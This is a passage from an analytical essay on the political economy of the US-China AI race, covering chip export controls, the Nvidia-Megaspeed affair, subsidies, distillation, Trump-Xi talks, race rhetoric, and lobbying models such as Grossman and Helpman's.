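| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted fast memory chips and blacklisted 140 more Chinese organisations | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
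| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, another chip designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted firms, then suspended this in November for a year | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Opened a path for sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25 percent tariff | Looser |
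| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign units need licences too | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricted sales to data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries | Tighter |

Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with each limit. After the first, it reduced the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. BIS then based its limits on a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

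The January 2026 relaxation, which covered chips such as Nvidia's H200, came with many conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half its shipments of that chip to American customers. The company must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

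Very few H200s reached China. In February 2026, an American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, another official still described the quantity as very small (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then, the Chinese government was the main obstacle.

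### Who moved the controls?

Race models explain the period of the first controls better than Stigler's theory does. Those controls are hard to explain by lobbying, because they hurt some of America's most successful companies. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in the Cairo Review, counts Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research among the losers. It traces the policy to AI safety researchers who wanted to govern AI by limiting computing power, to Washington think tanks and to officials such as Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

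AI developers later acquired a commercial interest in the controls. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the government to keep them strict. It may have wanted protection from the Chinese models that compete with its own, but a company that feared a hostile rival would have made the same request.

The relaxations of 2025 look more like the work of a domestic coalition. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied President Trump to drop the H20 ban, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Business-minded advisers agreed, but security experts, including former officials of the first Trump administration, called the reversal "a strategic misstep". A model that assigns the United States a single payoff cannot represent this disagreement.

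Neither approach gives enough weight to what China could withhold. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. In the early race models, rivals don't need anything from each other. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) makes the related criticism that people misleadingly project the contest between AI companies onto states whose supply chains depend on each other.

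The payments are even harder to explain with a race model. The US government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when the H200s arrive from Taiwan for their compulsory tests. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging fees in connection with licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says that the arrangement's legality is debatable but that chip companies are unlikely to challenge it, since the government could then refuse their licences. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these chips to China, the government would get about $2.5 billion, so it would have a financial reason to let its rival buy more.

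### What the Megaspeed affair changed

Nvidia argued that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026, Huang told a podcaster that conceding that market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

In November Jensen Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. Intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

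Days later, on 16 November, BIS issued its new rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the rule restricts sales to data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the rule as "long-awaited", so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. BIS skipped the usual public comment period, but it had also done so for the January relaxation.

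The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling H200s in China. The government still allowed the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026), so Nvidia's policy was briefly stricter than the law.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his statement for the Senate two days later, he said only that he had not believed it was doing so. Hanson (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement. At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed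 the law. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics fits these events fairly well. Nvidia won its relaxations through private access to the president and lost ground once the story became widely known, though it kept that access. Trump called Huang twice during the weeks away from the job, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. Congress is considering tighter controls that could pass with a year-end defence bill, making them harder for a president to trade away.

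As Leung predicted, export controls became the main restriction, and governments mostly justified them on national security grounds. But the controls applied to chips, and Leung's case studies had left out microprocessors. The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but the US government withdrew it before it could have much effect.

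### Subsidies, shares and town votes

In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion for chip factories and created a 25 percent tax credit for them. Phenomenal World links the act to pandemic shortages and to the failure of President Biden's social programme in Congress, after which rivalry with China became the easiest argument for public spending. In this account, many legislators believed China was a threat, but that threat also helped hold together a domestic coalition that wanted factories.

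Other governments also funded their chip industries. The European Union adopted its own Chips Act in 2023, hoping to mobilise €43 billion, and in 2024 China started a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan. Krugman would have expected such spending in an industry with so few producers. It isn't clear who provoked whom, because China had already published its plan for a complete chip industry in 2014.

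Europe is the clearest test of whether rivalry requires hostility, because its AI companies compete mainly with those of an ally, the United States. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and the EU later delayed some of its own AI rules. Strategic trade theory, unlike Armstrong's model, predicts such measures even between allies.

The American government went beyond subsidies. In August 2025 it turned about $8.9 billion in grants, most of them from the CHIPS Act, into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. The Defense Department also took a large share in the operator of the Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California and agreed to buy its output for ten years. Weiss expected security agencies to avoid owning AI firms, and neither company develops AI. But a government that buys shares and takes a share of export revenue is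 using methods that Johnson associated more with Asian ministries than with Washington, so it is uncertain whether countries are keeping to their old institutions.

Little of this money helps ordinary businesses use AI. The main federal programme that advises small manufacturers on new technology had a budget of about $175 million a year. Five years of that budget would be less than a fortieth of the CHIPS Act's factory subsidies. Neither sum is only for AI, but Olson's theory implies this imbalance. China has set high targets for the use of AI across its economy, but it is harder to tell how much funding supports them.

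Race models also leave out the people who live near data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

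Residents beat some of the richest companies in the world in these votes, which is consistent with Olson's theory. A data centre spreads its benefits across all of a company's customers and concentrates much of its burden in one town, where neighbours can easily organise. Companies can still build elsewhere in the country, but if enough towns refuse, a government that wants to race will have to pay communities more or override them.

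### How China's plans reach its cities and firms

The 2017 Chinese plan that Ding analysed left much of the work to provinces and cities. Bartley (2025) writes in a short commentary, *China's AI Development Trajectory*, that local officials treat the plan as an invitation to compete with each other within Beijing's limits, and that they put the economic promise of AI ahead of the central government's defence and security aims. The older plan for chips had suffered badly from weak coordination. Beijing wanted the country to meet 70 percent of its own demand for chips by 2025, but estimates for 2024 were about 30 percent.

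A district government in Wuhan backed HSMC, a company that planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory although its founders had little experience in the industry. The money ran out, and the district took over the company in 2020 with the factory unfinished. Evans would say that the officials had close ties to the firm but lacked the knowledge to judge it. One failure can't establish that this was the cause, since inexperienced private investors also lose money on chips.

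Studies of larger samples have produced mixed results. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examined subsidies to companies listed on Chinese stock markets from 2007 to 2018. The subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, and recipients' productivity did not grow faster afterwards. These are correlations across many industries, and some subsidies may have been meant to save jobs.

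Government purchases of AI seem to have done more. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 incidents of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. Companies that won such contracts produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning than before. This before-and-after comparison may exaggerate the effect if growing companies were more likely to win. Still, officials were buying AI to control their own population, and their purchases helped build an industry without a race against another country.

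Rivalry has since made China act more like a single player. Bartley dates the change to 2022, when the central government began to coordinate AI projects more closely, and American controls gave it another reason to do so. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries. If outside pressure pushes states to centralise, the race models' assumption that a state acts as a single player becomes more accurate as a race intensifies. Bartley thinks China is still somewhere between a unified planner and a set of competing interests.

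Chinese developers and their government have disagreed about buying Nvidia's chips. After Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that America wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology, Beijing told them not to buy H20s and then banned purchases of Nvidia's chips. In July 2026 it prepared to allow limited purchases of H200s. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies that lacked chips for training, and thought self-sufficiency was still the goal. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

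Beijing kept the best available chips from its developers to protect demand for chips from companies such as Huawei, much as MITI restricted IBM in Japan around 1960. A government that wanted only to win the next stage of a race would have let its developers have the best chips. Fear of depending on a hostile supplier was also a reason for the restriction, so it was probably both industrial policy and security policy.

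### Can a follower copy its way to the front?

Chinese developers have another way to catch up, called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to answer similarly, without needing the stronger model's weights. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

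In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

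In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials and AI companies both have reasons to prefer the first explanation, since it implies that the chip controls were sound and that Chinese engineers achieved less by themselves.

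Distillation weakens the argument that a small lead in AI will quickly become decisive, because that argument assumes the follower can't copy the leader. But the follower can't distil a model until it is released. Suppose an American company releases a model six months after training it, and a Chinese company needs three more months to distil it. If the Chinese company relied on distillation alone, it would stay at least nine months behind, however many chips it had.

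The leader can lengthen the delay before rivals catch up by keeping its best models to itself, but then it can't sell them. Nvidia faces the same choice with its chips. Leung's histories suggested that governments would control physical equipment more easily than knowledge, and so far they have. Smugglers have to move computers across a border, while someone distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, needs only an account.

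### What did Trump and Xi agree on?

The two presidents met three times in 2026. After the September summit in Washington, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed to create a channel for AI safety. The White House also said that both leaders would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a weaker result, in which the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative saw "no specific new AI developments".

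In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not explain them. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes a television interview in which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

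Trump and Xi's promise to keep military AI under human control did not appear in any written statement from their talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it was firmer because both governments put in writing that humans should control those decisions.

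Whether a race model can explain such talks depends on the payoffs. Suppose two states play the game between Lab A and Lab B, and one promises to be careful. In the original version, a state that plans to rush gets 3 points if its rival is careful and 1 if the rival also rushes. It wants the rival to be careful, so it would make the promise even if it were lying, and the rival has no reason to believe it. If rushing past a careful rival brings nothing extra, a state that rushes gets 1 point whatever its rival does. It gains nothing by lying, so the rival has more reason to believe the promise.

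Talks without verification therefore make sense for states that distrust each other but would both prefer caution. An incident channel could help such states, since each would learn sooner when the other had a reason to slow down. In the original version, states would need inspections or penalties, and Washington and Beijing have agreed on neither. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global AI regulation at the time of the November summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. This supports the prediction that states avoid binding limits without checks on their rivals. It does not show whether they would accept limits with such checks, because nobody has offered them.

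The summits were also about much more than AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) lists about $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Farmers and importers wanted the presidents to meet regardless of what happened on AI. Political economy explains the meetings fairly easily, but it explains less well why AI was on the agenda.

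The other race prediction, that states loosen safety rules when a rival is close, is hard to test in the United States. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some developers to share safety test results with the government. The same day, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which convinced many Americans that China was close behind. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so R1 can't have caused it.

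### Which companies work for the military?

American AI companies became more willing to do military work as the technology matured. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and a year later Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

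Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over the terms of the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings that spring were mixed.

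OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement contained similar limits, but many users were angry and some switched to Claude. OpenAI revised the terms within days.

The companies split, as Leung had forecast, though Anthropic supplied the military and objected to certain uses rather than refusing the work altogether. The forecast that willing sellers would face little backlash was wrong about OpenAI. Leung's point about the reputations of companies with many ordinary users fits OpenAI better, since few companies have more users.

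The episode counts against Weiss's expectation that security agencies would offer terms to suit commercial firms. It also contradicts a simple race model, in which a state that feared China would be unlikely to try to cut its armed forces off from one of its best developers. Officials may have believed that a supplier with a veto was a greater danger than losing some of the lead over China. If so, the quarrel was mainly over who controls the technology.

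### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

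In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The request resembles the NSA's attempt to review academics' papers in Leung's cryptography case, and it is an early sign of the tighter control over research that Leung's model implies. But one request is weak evidence, and the agency that made it seems to have simply asked when it could have sought legal powers.

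In the 1970s the NSA made its request to university researchers, who wanted to publish and had little to lose by refusing. The two companies it asked in 2026, however, want government contracts, have to protect their customers and had already decided to keep the details private. The agency may therefore get much of the secrecy it wanted without getting the pause.

That secrecy will help only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). The NSA had the same problem with encryption, and AI models may now let more outsiders make such discoveries themselves.

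## Is talk of an AI race itself a political tool?

Race models assume rivals who already want to beat each other. A political economist would also ask who told the rivals they were in a race, and what those people gained by saying so. If companies can win subsidies or escape regulation by warning that China is about to overtake America, they have a reason to give the warning whether or not it is true.

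An early paper on this problem, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either a race or talk of one could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation. But they wrote that talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

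### What people ask for in China's name

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how companies and security officials used rivalry with China in disputes over antitrust, privacy and public spending. In 2018 a photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had brought to a congressional hearing. If anyone proposed splitting up the company, his prepared answer included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021, when Congress was considering several antitrust bills, a trade group that included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper calling the bills a danger to national security. Twelve former security officials sent a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

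The argument against privacy rules was much the same. Zuckerberg told senators that if companies had to get consent for facial recognition, America could fall behind China, and the US Chamber of Commerce later criticised a federal privacy bill on similar grounds. AI Now replied that China was writing its own data protection laws and had taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent.

A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. One proposed remedy was a shared computing service for researchers. AI Now expected the service to rent its computers from the large companies that dominated the industry, so public money meant to reduce their dominance would go to them.

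The argument returned in 2025, in the campaign to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The leader of a technology trade association called the proposed ten-year moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that different rules in each state would slow America down in that race, and advertisements warned against letting China get ahead. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, so invoking competition with China doesn't always work.

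*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a Transformer article based on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, shows that companies have defended many different policies by invoking such a race.

| Who invoked China | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | Fewer duties for AI companies it invests in |
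| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Cheaper inputs and a large customer |
| Anthropic | Stricter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Sales in China |

Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the same race, and each company's conclusion suited its business interests, although people who share a goal can also sincerely disagree about how to reach it.

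### Who started it?

For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a contest. Most of these descriptions were meant to explain events. Some people used the idea to argue for a change, and those in the United States came mostly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. That fits the political economist's suspicion, although the study doesn't match each speaker with a particular demand.

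A much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 American news sources. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and the researchers recorded 1,702 uses of the competition frame. The frame's use peaked in 2015 as a share of AI articles. The biggest source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. By the study's figures, it and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for about 30 percent of all uses.

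The researchers searched for words like "battle" and "competition" close to a mention of AI, and they also counted ordinary business rivalry. A press release about a student programming contest could have qualified. The results are therefore weak evidence that companies spread the idea of an AI race through their press releases, and the 2015 peak is a poor guide to when people began to talk of a race with China.

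The phrase "AI arms race" gives a better idea of when race talk spread. According to Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, the phrase had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018, though such counts are crude. In between, China published its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Chinese plan, as quoted in Ó hÉigeartaigh's conference slides *AGI* (2019), refers to building "China's first-mover advantage". Governments therefore supplied much of the early material for race talk. American companies picked it up quickly, and Zuckerberg was using it in Congress within a year.

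Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words of talk about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a journey that was also a race, while campaigners and academics kept changing their descriptions. Industry's consistency could reflect a rehearsed message or a shared belief. Politicians had adopted similar language by then. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests, among both company witnesses and senators. None of these studies traces the race argument from a company's first use of it to a change in the law.

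### A real race can also be useful

A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, but they can't show that it is false. A company that sells locks gains from warning about burglars, and the warning may still be true. The same person can also be both sincere and self-interested, combining the roles of Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers.

At least some officials believed what they said about an AI race. Axios journalists reported that President Biden's senior staff were blunter about China in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their report that officials had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". If the race had been only a cover story, officials would more likely have emphasised it in public and dropped it in private. Still, people who profited from spreading the belief could have persuaded them of it.

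Much of the disagreement is over which race people mean. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two real races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts the first but calls a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, considers the competition real but questions some claims about it, such as that whoever builds artificial general intelligence first gains a permanent advantage. Arbel and Tokson also think an American lead is worth having, but they argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors, so a lead is too small and temporary to justify abandoning ordinary regulation.

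Spending is one way to check whether a country is racing. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compared American military rhetoric with what the United States was investing. In 2026 Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, gave a congressional committee more recent figures. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, roughly nine times as much per company each year. But Chan also noted that Chinese developers lack chips and capital, so they may be spending less only because they can't spend more.

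A government's plans give some idea of what it would do with more money. Transformer reports that China's main blueprint for AI never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, but a large one would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

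Private documents would help most if they contained a company's own estimate of Chinese progress. Zuckerberg's notes are less useful because they show that he had prepared an argument, but not that he disbelieved it. A better example is a 2017 meeting that Transformer recounts, citing the New Yorker. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement, and Altman may have believed the claim.

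The most convincing evidence that speakers believe their own warnings about a race is that they act against their own interests. Meta has given little evidence of this kind. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reports that the company gave more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, which called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. Meanwhile, Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on them. A company that was afraid of helping China would probably have kept its models to itself. Meta could answer that America wins when the world builds on American technology, which is how David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, defined winning.

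Anthropic does somewhat better, because it delayed training its next model partly to improve security. A clearer test would be whether companies that warn about China support strict and expensive security rules for themselves. A company that only wanted less regulation would oppose them. Such rules would help protect a lead over China, because a stolen model could wipe out much of it, and Arbel and Tokson note that many American AI companies have inadequate defences against foreign spies.

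### Can the talk make itself true?

Race talk can change a race by changing what rivals believe about each other. It makes no difference in the original game between Lab A and Lab B, where rushing is always the better choice. But suppose two governments are playing the version in which a government gains nothing extra by rushing past a careful rival, so each is careful only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. A government that puts the chance at 70 percent is careful. If lobbyists persuade it that the chance is only 40 percent, it rushes. Its rival sees this and rushes too, so the lobbyists' claim, which was false at first, becomes true.

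Talk can also increase enmity, which Armstrong's model treats as fixed. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance. In the model, an enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability and µ is 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the safety level from 1 to 0.5. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent, although neither team has become more capable.

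Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way a "hyperstition". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, similarly argued years earlier that the story of an AI arms race misjudged the technology's risks and added new ones.

There is little direct evidence that American talk of an AI race has led China to race. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only an anecdote, and the chip controls of 2022 explain Beijing's closer coordination of AI projects better than any speech does. If talk alone were enough, nine years of it should have had more effect than Rendall and colleagues found, though they warn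 that the United States could still provoke China into racing.

### Did researchers spread the idea by modelling it?

Some researchers claimed that an AI race was already under way, rather than only assuming one in a model. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ambitions of companies and governments showed that a race "has been triggered". *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues for abandoning race thinking, but it too states that in practice an AI race "has long since established itself". In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the AI safety movement, guesses that some people heard transhumanists (people who hope technology will transform humanity) talk about an AI race and repeated it without thinking, but he gives no data.

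There is better evidence that people from the field gained influence. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the work behind the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues built their model. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, another think tank that shaped the Biden administration's views. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, so the article is a little more credible because it criticises a network that includes its own backer.

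These connections show that researchers reached positions of power, but not that race models persuaded anyone. There is no good evidence that the models led governments or companies to think of AI as a race. A memo that used a model to justify a policy would be evidence, as would an official who remembered being convinced by one. The timing doesn't suggest such an influence either, since Armstrong and colleagues published their model in 2013 and the phrase "AI arms race" was still rare online three years later.

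The models were also poorly suited to promoting a race, since Armstrong and colleagues recommended fewer teams and less enmity. CSET cited their paper to support a warning against the arms race narrative. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the best paper award at a 2018 AI ethics conference for their own warning, so criticism of race talk was not a fringe view among researchers. Researchers did not always heed these warnings. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, an AI safety researcher complains to the Center for AI Safety that its newsletter's wording could encourage a "them-vs-us mindset".

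Transformer found that three ideas were most popular among American policymakers: that artificial general intelligence was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People in the AI safety movement had discussed all three for years. These ideas concern the size and timing of the prize, which Armstrong's model assumes. If researchers helped start a race, they probably did so more by describing the prize than by modelling the competition for it.

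## Can race models and political economy be combined?

The players in a game-theoretic model can be a trade association and a senator as well as rival laboratories, and economists have modelled lobbying as a game for decades. Political scientists have similarly described diplomacy as a game in which each head of government plays against foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. Several recent models of AI development include a regulator or a government, but usually one that nobody can lobby.

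### How to buy a tariff

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, treated tariffs, which are taxes on imports, as something that governments sell to industries. Each industry with a lobby first promises the government a contribution for every policy it might choose. A steel lobby might offer $1 million for a 5 percent tariff on steel and $3 million for a 10 percent tariff. The government then picks the policy with the highest value of

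β × public welfare + (1 − β) × total contributions

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the government cares only about welfare, and contributions buy nothing.

The model gives an exact tariff for each industry. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, an empirical study that borrows the model's title, use a version equivalent to

t/(1 + t) = (I − α)/(β/(1 − β) + α) × z/e

Here t is the tariff, I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby. The ratio z is the industry's output divided by competing imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises.

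Suppose half the population belongs to a lobby, the government gives welfare and contributions equal weight, and z/e is 1. An industry with a lobby then gets a tariff of 50 percent. An industry without one gets a tariff of minus 25 percent, which is a subsidy for competing imports, because members of the other lobbies want its products to be cheap. But if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, all tariffs are zero, because the lobbies' combined interest is the same as the public's. As in Olson's theory, the harm comes from only some people being organised.

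In a later version with elections, parties can spend contributions on advertising that sways uninformed voters. Grossman and Helpman's *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000) reports that parties in this version care more about public welfare when more voters understand the issue. This resembles Culpepper's finding that business loses influence once the public pays attention.

The original model is unrealistic in several ways. Song (2008), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, objects that it gives lobbies full control of the agenda, has them make an offer for every possible policy and leaves out the legislature. Real contributions may also buy a meeting with a politician rather than a particular policy. An AI company that wanted to stop a bill would face committees, amendments and a possible veto, and it might need to succeed at only one of these stages.

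### Negotiating at two tables

At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States to stop controlling domestic oil prices. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to overcome its opponents at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant until the end.

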